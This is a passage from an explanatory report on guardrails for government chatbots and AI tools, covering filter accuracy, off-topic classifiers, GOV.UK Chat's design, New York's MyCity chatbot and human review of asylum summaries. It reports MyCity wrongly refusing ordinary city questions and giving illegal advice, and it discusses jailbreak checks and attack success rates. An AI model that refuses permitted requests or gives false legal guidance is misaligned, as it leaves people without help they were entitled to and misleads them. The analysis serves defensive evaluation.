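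The bottom row shows a filter that blocks everything. Because 76.6% of the texts in RabakBench are unsafe, such a filter would have a recall of 100% and a precision of 76.6%, which gives an F1 of about 87. Only two scores in the table, both LionGuard 2's, are higher. The real filters are still more useful than blocking everything, because they let through at least some safe texts, which F1 doesn't count. But the table can't show how many ordinary requests any of them would block.

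RabakBench also favours LionGuard 2 in two ways. The three LLMs that labelled LionGuard 2's training data also labelled the benchmark, using the same categories, so a high score partly reflects agreement with those models. About a fifth of the benchmark's original texts came from an automated search for cases that any of five existing filters got wrong. OpenAI's and Azure's filters were among the five, which pushes their scores down. The search can't fully explain their scores on Singlish, since Google Model Armor and Llama Guard 4 were not among the five and did no better.

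In a smaller test, native speakers wrote 391 cases by hand, including harmless requests containing alarming words. LionGuard 2 classified 85.5% of the Chinese cases correctly, 79.5% of the Malay and 40.7% of the Tamil. Blocking everything would have been correct for 84%, 84% and 67% respectively, again because most of the cases were unsafe. Tamil is one of Singapore's official languages, so an agency relying on this filter alone would protect citizens who use Tamil much less well than others.

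Filters can also block harmless text when it uses local expressions. "Jump down MRT track", a reference to Singapore's metro, is a common Singlish way of expressing frustration, but most of the filters tested in *Lost in Localization* flagged it as a serious sign of self-harm.

LionGuard 2 can also block a text without assigning it to a category. Its overall score and its category scores come from separate parts of the classifier, and on RabakBench's Singlish texts the overall score flagged 10% of texts that no category score did. Tan and colleagues keep the overall score because it improves the results and many developers want a single yes or no. In those cases, an agency that has to explain a block to a member of the public would have no category to cite.

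### Detecting off-topic requests

A harmful-content filter will pass a request for a computer program, even if the chatbot is supposed to explain healthcare policy. An agency can't list every forbidden topic in advance, and before launch it has no real requests to learn from. *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology* (Chua, Chan and Khoo, 2024) describes GovTech's solution, which compares each request with the chatbot's system prompt. A request is off-topic if it is irrelevant to the domain or scope the prompt sets out.

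The researchers had GPT-4o write more than two million pairs of system prompts and requests, half of them on-topic, and used some of these to train two small classifiers. One turns the system prompt and the request into separate embeddings and compares them, and the other processes them together as one text. Both take the system prompt as input, so either can be used with a new chatbot without retraining.

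On 17,201 pairs held out from training, the classifier that processes both texts together reached 99% precision and 99% recall. Instructing GPT-4o to refuse off-topic requests gave 94% precision and 97% recall. Comparing ordinary embeddings, with no special training, gave 97% precision but caught only 42% of the off-topic requests.

The 99% figures probably overstate performance in live use. GPT-4o wrote both the training and the test pairs, and real people may write differently. Off-topic requests also made up half the test set. If only 2% of a chatbot's real requests were off-topic, the same recall and false-positive rate would give a precision of about 67%.

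The researchers also tested the classifiers on harmful requests from other datasets, reasoning that a request for something dangerous is off-topic for almost any government chatbot. On a set of harmful prompts from Singapore, the classifier that processes the texts together caught 74%, and the one that embeds them separately caught 86%. Neither was trained to recognise harm, so an off-topic filter can give some protection against attacks that nobody has labelled yet.

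The method needs a narrow system prompt, because hardly anything is off-topic if the prompt is "help staff with their work". The classifiers also score one request at a time, so "And what about my mother?" could look irrelevant even when it follows a question about benefits. GovTech has used the filter internally since September 2024, typically with thresholds between 0.4 and 0.6. *Fence* (2026) extends the approach by training small models on synthetic data for a single application and checking the answer as well as the request. These models outperformed LLMs that were only given instructions in a prompt.

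### Adding a second filter

An agency that worries about the 10 misses in the earlier example might add another filter with the same error rates. The outcome depends on whether the system blocks a request when either filter flags it or only when both do. If the two filters make their errors independently, the expected numbers are:

| Set-up | Hostile requests missed | False blocks | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
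| One filter | 10 | 98 | 66% |
| Two filters, block if either flags | 0.5 | 195 | 51% |
| Two filters, block only if both flag | 19.5 | 1 | 99% |

With the "either" rule, a hostile request gets through only if both filters miss it. The chance of that is 5% × 5%, or 0.25%, which is one request in 400. But an acceptable request now has to pass both filters, and the chance of that is 99% × 99%, or about 98%, so false blocks nearly double. The "both" rule almost eliminates false blocks but nearly doubles the misses.

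Independence is an optimistic assumption because texts that one filter misses tend to be hard for others too. Developers train filters on similar data, mostly in standard English, and often use the same few LLMs to label it. In *Lost in Localization*, Amazon's filter, Google's Perspective API and the open-source WildGuard all had F1 scores below 3 on the Tamil texts. They must have missed nearly all the unsafe texts, so combining them would have achieved very little.

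Suppose the second filter misses 40% of the hostile requests that the first one missed, instead of 5%. Under the "either" rule, 4 hostile requests would get through instead of 0.5. That is still fewer than the 10 that the first filter misses, but a risk assessment that multiplied the two miss rates would understate the number getting through eightfold. Shared errors also weaken the "both" rule, because a harmless idiom that triggers one filter will often trigger the other.

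Two filters are more likely to fail on different texts if they check for different things. An off-topic filter checks whether a request is relevant to the system prompt, so it may catch a hostile request in unfamiliar slang that a harmful-content filter misses. An agency can measure how much the filters' failures overlap by running both on the same labelled texts and counting how many only the first misses, how many only the second misses, and how many both miss.

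False blocks also add up when each filter covers a different risk. If a chatbot runs five filters, each with a false-positive rate of 1%, and blocks whatever any of them flags, it could stop up to 5% of acceptable requests. In the example, that is as many as 490 people instead of 98. An agency should therefore test the filters together and leave out any its use case does not need. For example, an internal tool that drafts press releases from published reports may not need a personal-data filter.

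### What no filter can guarantee

Better training can reduce a filter's errors, but the theorem that Amer and colleagues published in November 2026 shows that no filter can be perfect for some rules. These rules are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can determine for every text whether the rule forbids it. If a rule is decidable, such an algorithm exists and can serve as a perfect filter.

An undecidable rule can't have a perfect filter. If someone had one, they could use it to find out whether the rule forbids any given text. They would try every combination of prompt and random choices in turn until the model produced that text, then check whether the filter blocked it. The search would always end, because the theorem assumes a model that can produce any text. Since a perfect filter makes no mistakes, this procedure would be an algorithm that decides the rule, which is impossible for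 an undecidable rule.

The same reasoning explains why the filter must make infinitely many errors. If it made only finitely many, a programmer could list them as exceptions and correct each one, producing the perfect filter that the theorem rules out. A filter that never lets a forbidden text through must therefore block infinitely many permitted ones.

No filter can enforce a ban on programs that would ever perform a harmful action, such as deleting a database, without error, because whether a program would do so is undecidable. Suppose someone takes a program that does nothing harmful and adds an instruction to delete the database once it finishes. The new program is harmful exactly when the original finishes, so a perfect filter could determine whether any given program finishes. Alan Turing's work in the 1930s established that no algorithm can do this for all programs.

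The theorem still allows very low error rates in practice. Real chatbots have a maximum answer length, so the number of possible outputs is finite, and a perfect filter exists in principle as an enormous list, although no general method can produce it. Even without a length limit, the average error can be as small as anyone likes. Amer and colleagues show this by taking a finite set of outputs that covers, say, 99.9% of what the model produces. A filter that passes only the permitted members of that set never lets through a forbidden text, and it blocks a permitted one less than 0.1% of the time. The theorem doesn't show how to sort the set correctly, and an agency can learn a real filter's error rate only by measuring it.

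A low average error is not enough if some users are trying to cause harm. Amer and colleagues put the expected loss from one request at no less than α × σ × λ, where α is the chance that an adversary sent it, σ is the chance that the adversary gets a forbidden output past the filter, and λ is the smallest loss such an output would cause. If 2% of requests are hostile and 5% of those succeed, 10 in every 10,000 requests will produce a harmful output. Some adversaries will also try again after a block, which raises their chance of success.

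For most of the rules that agencies write, unclear terms probably limit filters more than computability does. "Insulting" and "off-topic" have no exact definition, and people disagree about what they cover, so no filter can satisfy everyone. In *Lost in Localization*, the three labelling models' agreement with the consensus of human experts was between 0.68 and 0.72, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

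An agency that sets a maximum error rate should therefore also specify the kind of use and the kind of adversary the rate applies to, as Amer and colleagues recommend. For the chatbot in the example, the agency could require the filter to miss no more than 5% of an agreed set of hostile requests and block no more than 1% of acceptable requests in a sample of live traffic. It could then hold a supplier to those numbers.

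## Keeping a public chatbot to official guidance

A filter for harmful or off-topic text will usually let a wrong fee through. In *How we’re preventing AI misinformation at DBT*, Broome (2026) relays an example from the UK's Department for Business and Trade in which someone searches for the cost of setting up a charity and Google's AI summary gives £40 by post or £13 online. The official fees for incorporating a company have been £124 by post and £100 online since February 2026.

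A government chatbot can avoid many errors of this kind by drawing only on the government's own pages, a guardrail called source restriction. The UK's GOV.UK Chat and New York City's MyCity chatbot both used it, with very different results.

### How GOV.UK Chat answers a question

The UK's Government Digital Service (GDS) built the first prototype of GOV.UK Chat in July 2023. The chatbot first used OpenAI's models and later moved to Anthropic's Claude. GDS's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes the design, and DSIT, the UK's science and technology department, published a more detailed record in October 2025.

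GOV.UK has more than 700,000 pages, including many that would be no use to a chatbot. Before anyone asks a question, software uses labels such as document type to remove whole types of document that are likely to contain personal data, leaving roughly 100,000 pages. This can also remove useful pages of those types. The publishing system sends each new or edited page to the chatbot's index, so a changed fee can reach users without anyone retraining the model.

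The software then splits the pages at their headings into about 700,000 chunks, or seven per page on average. Each chunk keeps the headings above it and a description of its page. Without them, the chatbot could attach a sentence such as "You must apply within three months" to the wrong benefit.

The system uses an embedding model to find chunks of text close in meaning to the question. It then re-ranks them using weights that GDS gave to each type of document, so a current guide can move above an old press release that uses the same words as the question.

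The question also has to pass several checks. The system uses simple patterns to detect phone numbers, email addresses and card numbers, and if it finds one, it rejects the question and tells the user. An LLM also checks for jailbreak attempts and returns "pass" or "fail", according to Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails*. In a separate step called the question router, an LLM decides what the user wants and picks a response strategy from a fixed set, with different strategies for greetings, requests for advice and questions about guidance.

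If the router finds that GOV.UK could answer a question, the model receives the chunks and a system prompt. The prompt instructs it to use only this guidance, follow GOV.UK style and cite the content it used. GDS says the citations and a fixed input and output format have reduced invented links. GDS also instructs the model to ignore its training data, but the model can still fill gaps from that data.

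Finally, another LLM call checks the finished answer against a numbered list of rules on matters such as personal data, illegal activity and political rhetoric. It returns either an all-clear or the numbers of the rules the answer broke. GDS decided on this check in July 2024, after testers who attacked the system found problems the team did not think it could fix by rewording the prompt. *Output guardrails* records that the team considered a separate call for each rule, which would have been more transparent but slower and more expensive. It chose a single call and accepted the risk that one complex prompt might fail.

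### Partial answers, clarifying questions and refusals

When GOV.UK covers only part of a question, the chatbot gives a partial answer and directs the user to the closest guidance. The Government Digital Service's *'Active listening' for chat interfaces* gives the example of someone asking for a scout group's latest charity accounts. The chatbot can't see the accounts, but it can help the person find them. A partial answer limits what the model claims and still helps the user, provided it makes clear what is missing.

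The chatbot can now ask clarifying questions, a feature added because some people in the first public pilot got no answer when their phrasing left the chatbot unable to respond with confidence. Clarifying questions also make answers safer, because many rules depend on a fact that the user hasn't mentioned, such as a child's age. This only works if the model detects that the fact is missing.

GOV.UK Chat also declines to give advice or to answer questions that fall outside published guidance. Requests for advice can be hard to distinguish from requests for information. Many people would use "Who can claim Carer's Allowance?" and "Should I claim it?" interchangeably, although only the second is a request for advice. Because a model classifies the questions, similar ones may get different treatment.

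The day after the US government launched its America.gov chatbot, Lotz (2026) reported in *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020* that some users got answers about the 2020 election while others got refusals. According to The Straits Times, the chatbot still contradicted some of President Trump's other claims after it stopped discussing past elections. An agency that wants its chatbot to avoid a topic therefore needs to test it by asking the same question many times and in many wordings.

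### What the pilots measured

*5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes two public pilots that the Government Digital Service ran. In the first, 10,136 people asked a web version 23,838 questions. In the second, 641 people asked 2,670 questions over four weeks in the GOV.UK app.

The accuracy score rose from 76% in the earliest benchmark to 90% in the latest. Subject experts and automated tools judged the answers, counting one as accurate only if it met every standard for published GOV.UK content. An answer that covered only three parts of a four-part question would fail. GDS says the inaccurate answers were often incomplete in this way, so not all of the remaining 10% were invented. The improvement had several causes, including better underlying models, and the scores do not show how much any one guardrail contributed.

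The chatbot now answers 88% of in-scope questions. If the 90% accuracy applies to the questions it answers, then out of every 100 in-scope questions:

- 79 get an accurate answer (88% × 90%)
- 9 get an answer that is wrong or incomplete
- 12 get no answer

The 9 are more worrying than the 12, because someone who gets no answer at least knows to look elsewhere.

In a follow-up survey of app users, 73% found the chatbot useful and 64% were satisfied. GDS lists only 45 survey responses for the app study, so the 73% has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, even if the respondents were typical users.

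An answer took 10.7 seconds on average, partly because the system chains several model calls and partly because GDS chose a model for accuracy over speed. Users were more satisfied when the researchers simulated faster answers. One option is to stream answers, as most commercial chatbots do, so that users see the first words while the model is still writing the rest.

Streaming conflicts with the output check, which runs on the whole answer before it is released. By the time the check found a problem, the user would already have read part of the answer. The system could check each sentence before showing it, but that would take more calls, and a sentence can be acceptable alone and misleading in context. For example, "You can claim this allowance" would be wrong if the next sentence didn't give the income limit. GDS expects redesigning its guardrails for streaming to take substantial work.

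### What 508 blocked jailbreak attempts show

During the two pilots, GDS recorded 508 jailbreak attempts, and its guardrails stopped all of them. This does not mean that the failure rate is zero. Suppose each attempt has the same chance f of succeeding. The chance that all 508 fail is

(1 − f)^508.

The chance that all 508 attempts fail drops to 5% when f is about 0.59%. At 95% confidence, the results therefore rule out a guardrail failure rate above roughly 0.6%, or one successful attempt in 170. They are compatible with lower rates that would still matter at scale. If one attempt in 500 succeeded, all 508 would still fail about 36% of the time.

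Even the 0.6% bound depends on three assumptions. The first is that the attempts were independent. One person rewording the same attack twenty times provides much less evidence than twenty people trying different attacks. The second is that later attackers will resemble the pilot users, but a national launch may attract more skilled and persistent ones. The third is that GDS detected every attempt. If the count of 508 came mainly from the guardrails' own alerts, it would omit any attack that went unnoticed.

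The Government Digital Service (GDS) openly acknowledged in *GOV.UK Chat* (2024) that no LLM is immune to this risk and that its own testers had already produced inappropriate output. DSIT reports that the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, found the chatbot resilient overall but warned that nobody could guarantee that every attempt would fail. Ministers gave Parliament a simpler account. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Lloyd (2026) answered a question about safeguards by saying that the October 2025 pilot had "successfully prevented all attempted efforts" to get around them.

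### The launch and outside evidence

GDS released the chatbot to app users without publicity on 26 March 2026 and launched it officially on 14 May. According to Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026), more than 7,800 people asked it over 15,000 questions in those seven weeks, and it performed at the same level as in the latest pilot. At that level, up to about 1,300 answers would have been wrong or incomplete, and fewer if many questions were out of scope. *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* (Trendall, 2026) put the app's registered users at 563,000, all of whom can choose whether to turn the chatbot on. About 1.4% of them had used it by the official launch.

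Before the launch, Ian Murray, then the minister for digital government, told The Times that the chatbot was "much more accurate than the human context", a remark quoted in Public Sector Network's *AI is exposing the organisation*. The 90% score can't support this claim, because it measures the chatbot's answers against published guidance, not against call-centre staff's answers. The score also comes from GDS itself.

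GDS also says that its chatbot scores higher on government questions than widely used consumer assistants. The nearest public evidence is the Open Data Institute's comparison of 11 LLMs by Majithia and colleagues, which did not include GOV.UK Chat. Most models answered 7,355 questions each, and four OpenAI models answered a sample of 500. None could search GOV.UK, so the results show how models answer when they are not restricted to official sources.

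A small LLM marked the answers. The score is an F1, as for filters, but with different ingredients:

- Precision = supported claims ÷ all claims in the answer
- Recall = supported claims ÷ facts in the reference answer, up to a maximum of 1

Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest average, 0.87, and made about 17 more claims per answer than the reference did. The marking model was probably too lenient. An average of 0.87 requires a precision of at least 0.77, so the marking model must have marked most of those extra claims as supported by a reference answer only about 500 characters long.

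Long answers are a problem for someone who needs one fact, but asking for shorter ones did not reliably help. When the researchers gave the models three sample answers to imitate, six models wrote shorter answers, but five of those six scored lower.

These scores are not comparable with GDS's 90%, because they include partial credit and GDS's figure does not. Refusal rates are more informative. The models in the comparison hardly ever declined to answer, while GOV.UK Chat leaves 12% of in-scope questions unanswered. Some of that gap is deliberate, because GDS prefers no answer to a misleading one. The Open Data Institute also recommends keeping answers "tightly focused on authoritative sources", though its comparison did not test whether this works.

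### MyCity in New York

New York City launched its MyCity chatbot in September 2023, using Microsoft's AI service. The city promised business owners "trusted information from more than 2,000 NYC Business web pages". In March 2024, journalists tested it with questions a small business might ask. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* reports that the chatbot said employers could take workers' tips, shops could refuse cash, and landlords could reject tenants who pay with housing vouchers. All three practices are illegal, with rare exceptions for the vouchers.

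The tests do not show why a chatbot with official sources gave illegal advice. It may have retrieved the wrong passages, or found nothing useful and answered from its training. The second explanation seems plausible for the voucher question, since pages written for businesses may not cover housing law.

The city kept the chatbot online and made its warnings more prominent. Later it improved some answers and appeared to narrow the range of questions the chatbot would accept, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). In March 2025 it added articles from 311, the city's general information service, to the chatbot's sources.

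In December 2025, the New York City Comptroller, the city's elected financial watchdog, published its *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation*, which found that many of these refusals were mistakes. In the audit's examples, users asked about trash collection, business licences and cash assistance. The chatbot replied that its knowledge was limited to "New York City government topics", even though all three are city government topics. The technology office had reviewed 48 questions that the chatbot should have answered, and 23 had received no answer, including one asking who the mayor was.

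Small changes in wording changed the chatbot's answers. The auditors got no useful reply to "any summer camp park program for kid 5 year old", but got a detailed one when they moved the word "kid" to the end. "NYC" and "nyc" could also bring different results. The auditors point out that this is likely to affect people with learning disabilities and people who speak English as a second language more than others.

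The technology office disagreed with all seven of the audit's recommendations, including one to test the chatbot with deliberately difficult questions. It said it already did this, but the evidence it gave the auditors was a one-page summary of a 2023 test. In its response, published by the New York City Comptroller (2025), the office claimed accuracy of over 95%, "nearly zero hallucinations" and negative feedback on about 2.25% of responses.

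The dispute over these figures is largely about what to divide by. The auditors found that the office had calculated accuracy from the prompts it recorded instead of all the questions people asked. Calculated from all questions, accuracy for August 2025 was between 84.8% and 92.7%. The feedback figures differ even more. In July and August, 70 people rated an answer, and 50 of the ratings were negative. That is 71% of ratings, the auditors' figure, but only about 2% of the 2,200 questions, the office's figure. Neither is an error rate, because the office's method counts everyone who gave no rating as satisfied, and the auditors' figure covers only the 3% of cases in which someone clicked a button.

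The office's 95% is also higher than the 90% that GDS reports for GOV.UK Chat, but an accuracy figure means little without the standard used to judge the answers.

In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and listed it among possible budget savings. It cost around half a million dollars. By 4 February, more than two years after the test began, the city had removed the chatbot and posted a notice that the "beta test has ended".

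### Disclaimers

New York relied heavily on disclaimers. After the journalists' investigation, the chatbot's page told users to double-check its answers and not to treat them as legal or professional advice. When The Markup then asked whether it could use the chatbot for professional business advice, the chatbot replied, "Yes, you can". A model has no access to a warning on a web page unless the developers also include it in the prompt. The city later made visitors accept the chatbot's limitations before using it, but accepting them does not show that a visitor understood the risk.

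The Government Digital Service (GDS) tested whether people understood its warnings. GDS's *How we're designing GOV.UK Chat* (2024) reports that neither a short note on the start page nor a separate page of warnings worked well enough. Some users thought that answers could not be wrong because the information came from GOV.UK. Others expected to be able to spot any error. Restricting a chatbot to official sources can therefore make people trust it too much, even as it improves the answers.

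The team replaced the page with short messages that appear one at a time, followed by a choice between "I understand" and "tell me more". Just under 80% of research participants then understood that answers could be inaccurate. Earlier results were much lower, though the researchers had worded the question differently. People who understand that answers could be inaccurate may still not act on it.

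Each answer also links to the pages it is based on, under the heading "check this answer", so users can follow the warning. But many people use a chatbot to avoid reading the guidance, and they are the least likely to open the links.

### What restricting sources cannot prevent

Restricting a chatbot to official guidance works best against errors from other sources, such as an old fee on a commercial website. It doesn't correct errors on official pages or supply guidance that the government has never published. It also doesn't ensure that an answer includes everything that matters to the person asking.

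Suppose a page says that residents can apply for a heating grant and, under a later heading, that students cannot. The software splits the page at its headings, so the rule and the exception land in different chunks. When a student asks, "Can I get the heating grant if I live here?", the search finds only the first chunk, and the chatbot answers that residents can apply. The official page supports that answer and the link is correct, so a filter that compares the answer with the retrieved text would pass it, even though it misleads the student. Public Sector Network considers this a harder problem than an obvious hallucination, and GDS's finding that inaccurate answers were often incomplete suggests it may be common.

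The charity example has the same weakness. The official fee of £100 applies to a charity set up as a company, but charities can take other legal forms. A chatbot that quoted the fee without asking about the legal form could give the wrong answer even though it used the right source.

Retrieving more chunks makes it more likely that the exception reaches the model, but it also makes the prompt longer and adds irrelevant text. A clarifying question helps if the model can tell which circumstances matter. Guidance writers can also help by putting an exception under the same heading as its rule, so that the software is more likely to keep the two together.

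## Human review of AI output

A filter that compares an answer with its source can't detect an exception that the search didn't retrieve. Agencies add human review because a person who knows the rules might notice the omission. A reviewer checks each output before anyone relies on it, checks a sample afterwards, or reconsiders a case when the person affected appeals.

| When the review happens | What the reviewer needs to see | Time | Errors it can catch |
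|---|---|---|---|
| Before use, for every output | The output and the full source | About as long as reading the source, if the check is to be complete | False statements; omissions only if the reviewer reads the source |
| Afterwards, for a sample | The output, the source and a marking standard | The same for each item, but for far fewer items | Recurring faults, usually after staff have used the output |
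| On appeal | The decision, the reasons, the evidence and ideally the AI output | Often months | Errors behind a decision that somebody contests |

Reviewers can keep an error out of a decision only by checking the AI output before it is used. Sampling shows how often errors occur but leaves errors outside the sample uncorrected.

Omissions from an AI summary are hard to catch at any stage, because there is nothing in the text to look up. Page references make false statements much quicker to check, but a reviewer can find an omission only by reading the original document or already knowing the case.

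Some agencies combine more than one form of human review. The UK's Department for Business and Trade runs an AI summariser on its business advice website. Visitors decide for themselves whether its recommendations help, and the department's analysts review outputs monthly. Visitors are poorly placed to notice missing guidance, since they came to the site to find it.

### How many errors remain

If a share e of outputs is wrong and reviewers catch a share c of those, the share still wrong after review is

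e × (1 − c).

With 9% of summaries faulty and 80% of the faults caught, 1.8% remain. In 10,000 cases, that is 180 faulty summaries instead of 900.

The catch rate probably differs by type of error. Suppose the 9% consists of 4% with a false statement and 5% with an omission, and that reviewers catch 90% of the false statements but only 20% of the omissions. Then 0.4% + 4% = 4.4% remain, more than twice as many as before. An agency that measures its catch rate only on false statements would badly underestimate how many errors remain.

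Agencies can estimate e by checking a random sample, but small samples reveal little. The margin of error at 95% confidence is roughly

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n),

where p is the error rate and n the number of outputs checked. For an error rate of 9% and a sample of 30, this gives about plus or minus 10 percentage points. The sample can't distinguish a nearly perfect tool from one that gets almost a fifth of its summaries wrong. There is also a 6% chance that all 30 will be fine. Narrowing the margin to 2 points takes about 790 checks.

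The margin of error depends on how many outputs the reviewers check and hardly at all on their share of the total. A random sample of 200 gives about the same margin of error for 70,000 summaries as for 7,000.

### The Home Office pilots

The UK Home Office, which decides asylum claims, has published unusually detailed figures on AI summaries of case files. Its Asylum Case Summarisation tool uses an LLM to summarise interview transcripts, which can be 50 pages or longer. Its Asylum Policy Search tool finds and summarises official information about conditions in the countries people have fled. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) compared caseworkers who had each tool with colleagues who did not.

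| | Case summaries | Policy search |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot dates (2024) | May–June and September–October | October–December |
| Caseworkers with the tool | 60, then 45 | 50 |
| Caseworkers without it | 15 in each phase | 30 |
| Cases logged, with and without | 334 and 95 | 270 and 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |
| Survey responses used | 26 | 39 |
| Would keep using the tool | 65% | 54% |

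The 23 minutes saved were 32% of the review time, which implies that caseworkers took about 72 minutes to review a transcript without a summary and 49 with one. Staff logged these times themselves, and the Home Office chose the offices because they were available, so the figures are only a rough guide to a national rollout.

Technical specialists reviewed every summary before a caseworker used it. They removed 9% for being inaccurate or incomplete, and those cases went ahead without a summary. Even so, 23% of users were not fully confident in the summaries that passed, which is 6 people if the figure comes from the 26 survey responses. While 77% said the summary helped them understand the case quickly, only 42% thought it gave them the right amount of information. The search tool did somewhat better. 79% of users were confident that it represented the policy notes accurately, and 5% were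 not confident.

The designers left references to the transcript out of the pilot's summaries to keep the technology simpler, and some caseworkers said they saved little time as a result.

The Home Office also had a sample of decisions checked for quality and found that a similar proportion passed with and without each tool. It concluded that the summaries had not affected decision quality. But caseworkers saw only summaries that a specialist had already approved, so the pilot could not show what happens when a caseworker receives a faulty one. The pilot provided a value for e in the formula, 9%, but not for c.

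The evidence on over-reliance is also thin. None of the caseworkers interviewed felt that a summary had influenced their decision, but there were only 11 interviews, and people may not notice such an influence.

Ministers say that caseworkers still read everything, but Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, argues that the 23 minutes saved were minutes of reading the transcript, so the summary saves time only to the extent that it replaces that reading. Part of the saving could still be consistent with the ministers' claim. Caseworkers often return to a case after a break, and some described the summary as a refresher, so it may have spared them a second reading. The evaluation does not separate first readings from later ones, so it can't show which kind of reading the summary replaced.

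### After the rollout

The Home Office gave the search tool to all asylum caseworkers by July 2025 and the summary tool in April 2026. Open Rights Group, a digital rights organisation that campaigns against AI in immigration decisions, then spent six months investigating both. It worked with two MPs and used parliamentary questions, ministers' letters and freedom-of-information requests.

Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published in October 2026, reports that Home Office subject experts checked 0.3% of the summaries generated from April to July. According to EIN's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*, they checked 203 summaries and failed 22% at the first stage. They then examined 56 at a second stage and failed 30, or 15% of the 203.

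If the experts chose the summaries at random, the margin of error is about 6 points for the 22% first-stage failure rate and about 5 points for the 15%. Open Rights Group points out that both rates are well above the pilot's 9%, but they are hard to compare because the standard changed. Illingworth found in the Home Office's disclosures that a summary now fails if it is "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or scores 2 or below for consistency. The experts also score relevance, which covers whether the summary omits the most important facts, but a poor relevance score alone can't fail a summary. In the pilot, missing information was a reason for removal. The 22% could therefore exclude some summaries with serious omissions and include some that are accurate but unhelpful.

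The 0.3% figure is uncertain because the Home Office has not disclosed how many summaries it produced. The calculation uses an estimate of 70,000 cases, based on an average of 17,515 a month over four months. That estimate seems high. In *An inspection of asylum casework* (Tuckett, 2026), the independent borders inspector put the number of cases awaiting an initial decision at about 58,500 in October 2025. If the Home Office produced 20,000 summaries, the experts checked 1% of them.

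Expert review of 203 summaries could be enough to estimate an error rate, whatever share of the total that is, because precision depends on the number reviewed. It can't protect claimants whose summaries the experts don't review. If there were 20,000 summaries and 22% failed, about 4,400 would fail, and the experts would have seen about 45 of them. The caseworker's own reading would be the only check on the rest.

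The Home Office relies on caseworkers to read the evidence behind AI summaries. When an MP asked how it would keep inaccurate or incomplete summaries from reaching caseworkers, Norris (2026), in the ministerial written answer *Asylum*, described no check on summaries before use. He called the tool an aid and said that caseworkers must read all the evidence before deciding a claim. He also pointed to regular quality checks on whether the caseworker considered every document. These checks could catch a caseworker who ignored a medical report, but they do not test whether the summary was right.

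Caseworkers can report a bad summary to a dedicated inbox, which Illingworth says received seven reports in four months. Given the experts' failure rate, staff must have either missed most of the faults or not reported them, but the inbox can't show which.

The policy-search tool is now checked less than it was. In April 2026, Norris said that expert testing was continuing. According to EIN, his successor, Anna Turley, had confirmed by August that the testing had stopped.

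In October 2026 a Home Office spokesperson told WIRED that the department's OpenAI-based asylum tools "cannot be used in isolation and do not make decisions on claims". Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026) reports this reply and a commitment to publish updated evaluations. The borders inspectorate had asked Open Rights Group for more information while choosing its topics for the following year, but would not confirm whether it was considering inspecting the tools.

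Outsiders can't yet check much of this. In *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026), the UK's information regulator, the ICO, allowed the Home Office to withhold information about how it evaluated the pilots.

Open Rights Group also questions whether the tools have made the system faster. It calculated that monthly decisions since April 2026 were about 42% lower than a year earlier and that the average time from interview to decision had risen by 29%. Because the backlog had shrunk and staff turnover was high, these figures do not show that the tools slowed anyone down. But they are a reason not to assume that saving 23 minutes per transcript has sped up the system as a whole.

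### Do reviewers defer to AI?

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and to discount evidence against it. Its strength depends heavily on who is reviewing and what they are reviewing. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine tested online workers on tasks they had no stake in, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four that found no bias tested experts on tasks suited to their work. Three other studies also gave experts realistic tasks and found much weaker evidence of bias than the rest.

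Agency reviewers usually know their field, which probably helps them catch AI errors. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) provides further evidence from an experiment in which participants from the US Military Academy at West Point and members of the public did a series of identification tasks with advice from an AI system. On easy tasks where the advice was wrong, the West Point group's odds of following it were about 61% lower than the public's, though the plausible range is wide, from 19% to 81% lower. Participants' background in AI made no clear difference, so a general course on how AI works may do little to improve checking.

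Both results are a limited guide to summaries. Someone doing an easy identification task can see from the evidence in front of them that the advice is wrong, but a caseworker with a summary has to find the evidence first. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions while labelling data. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work or when they had a favourable view of AI. If the same holds for caseworkers, leaving page references out of a summary discourages them from checking it against the evidence.

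Reviewers may also defer to AI selectively. Human-AI Coevolution, an online collection of research summaries, describes earlier experiments on public-sector decisions in which participants overrode an algorithm when the evidence contradicted it, but were more likely to follow advice that matched ethnic stereotypes. An average catch rate could hide this pattern, so an agency using AI in asylum work would need to compare catch rates across nationalities. The Home Office acknowledges that its pilots were too small to test for differences in outcome across all characteristics.

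Good AI advice can improve officials' work considerably. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* summarises a randomised trial and a 14-week pilot of a chatbot for caseworkers who help people apply for US benefits. The chatbot improved their accuracy by an average of 40%, with the largest gains in the hardest cases. *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*, the developer's own account by Chen, Esposito and colleagues, reports that newer staff gained most. Newer staff are probably also the least able to recognise a wrong answer, so agencies that give them such a tool should test how they respond when it is wrong.

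Another AI system might be able to do some of the checking. Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026), in *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, studied this kind of help at a large Canadian child welfare agency. They used a small LLM and a program that groups texts by topic to compare families' service plans with caseworkers' notes, and labelled some notes by hand to test the LLM. The tools could track progress towards a plan's goals and so point out gaps in routine work. They failed to detect cases heading in a direction that only professional judgement would recognise as a concern, which is where the practitioners most wanted help. Software like this could remind a reviewer that nobody has recorded a promised visit, but it would be much less reliable at identifying an omitted remark that changes the meaning of a case.

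### A safeguard, or a way to shift blame?

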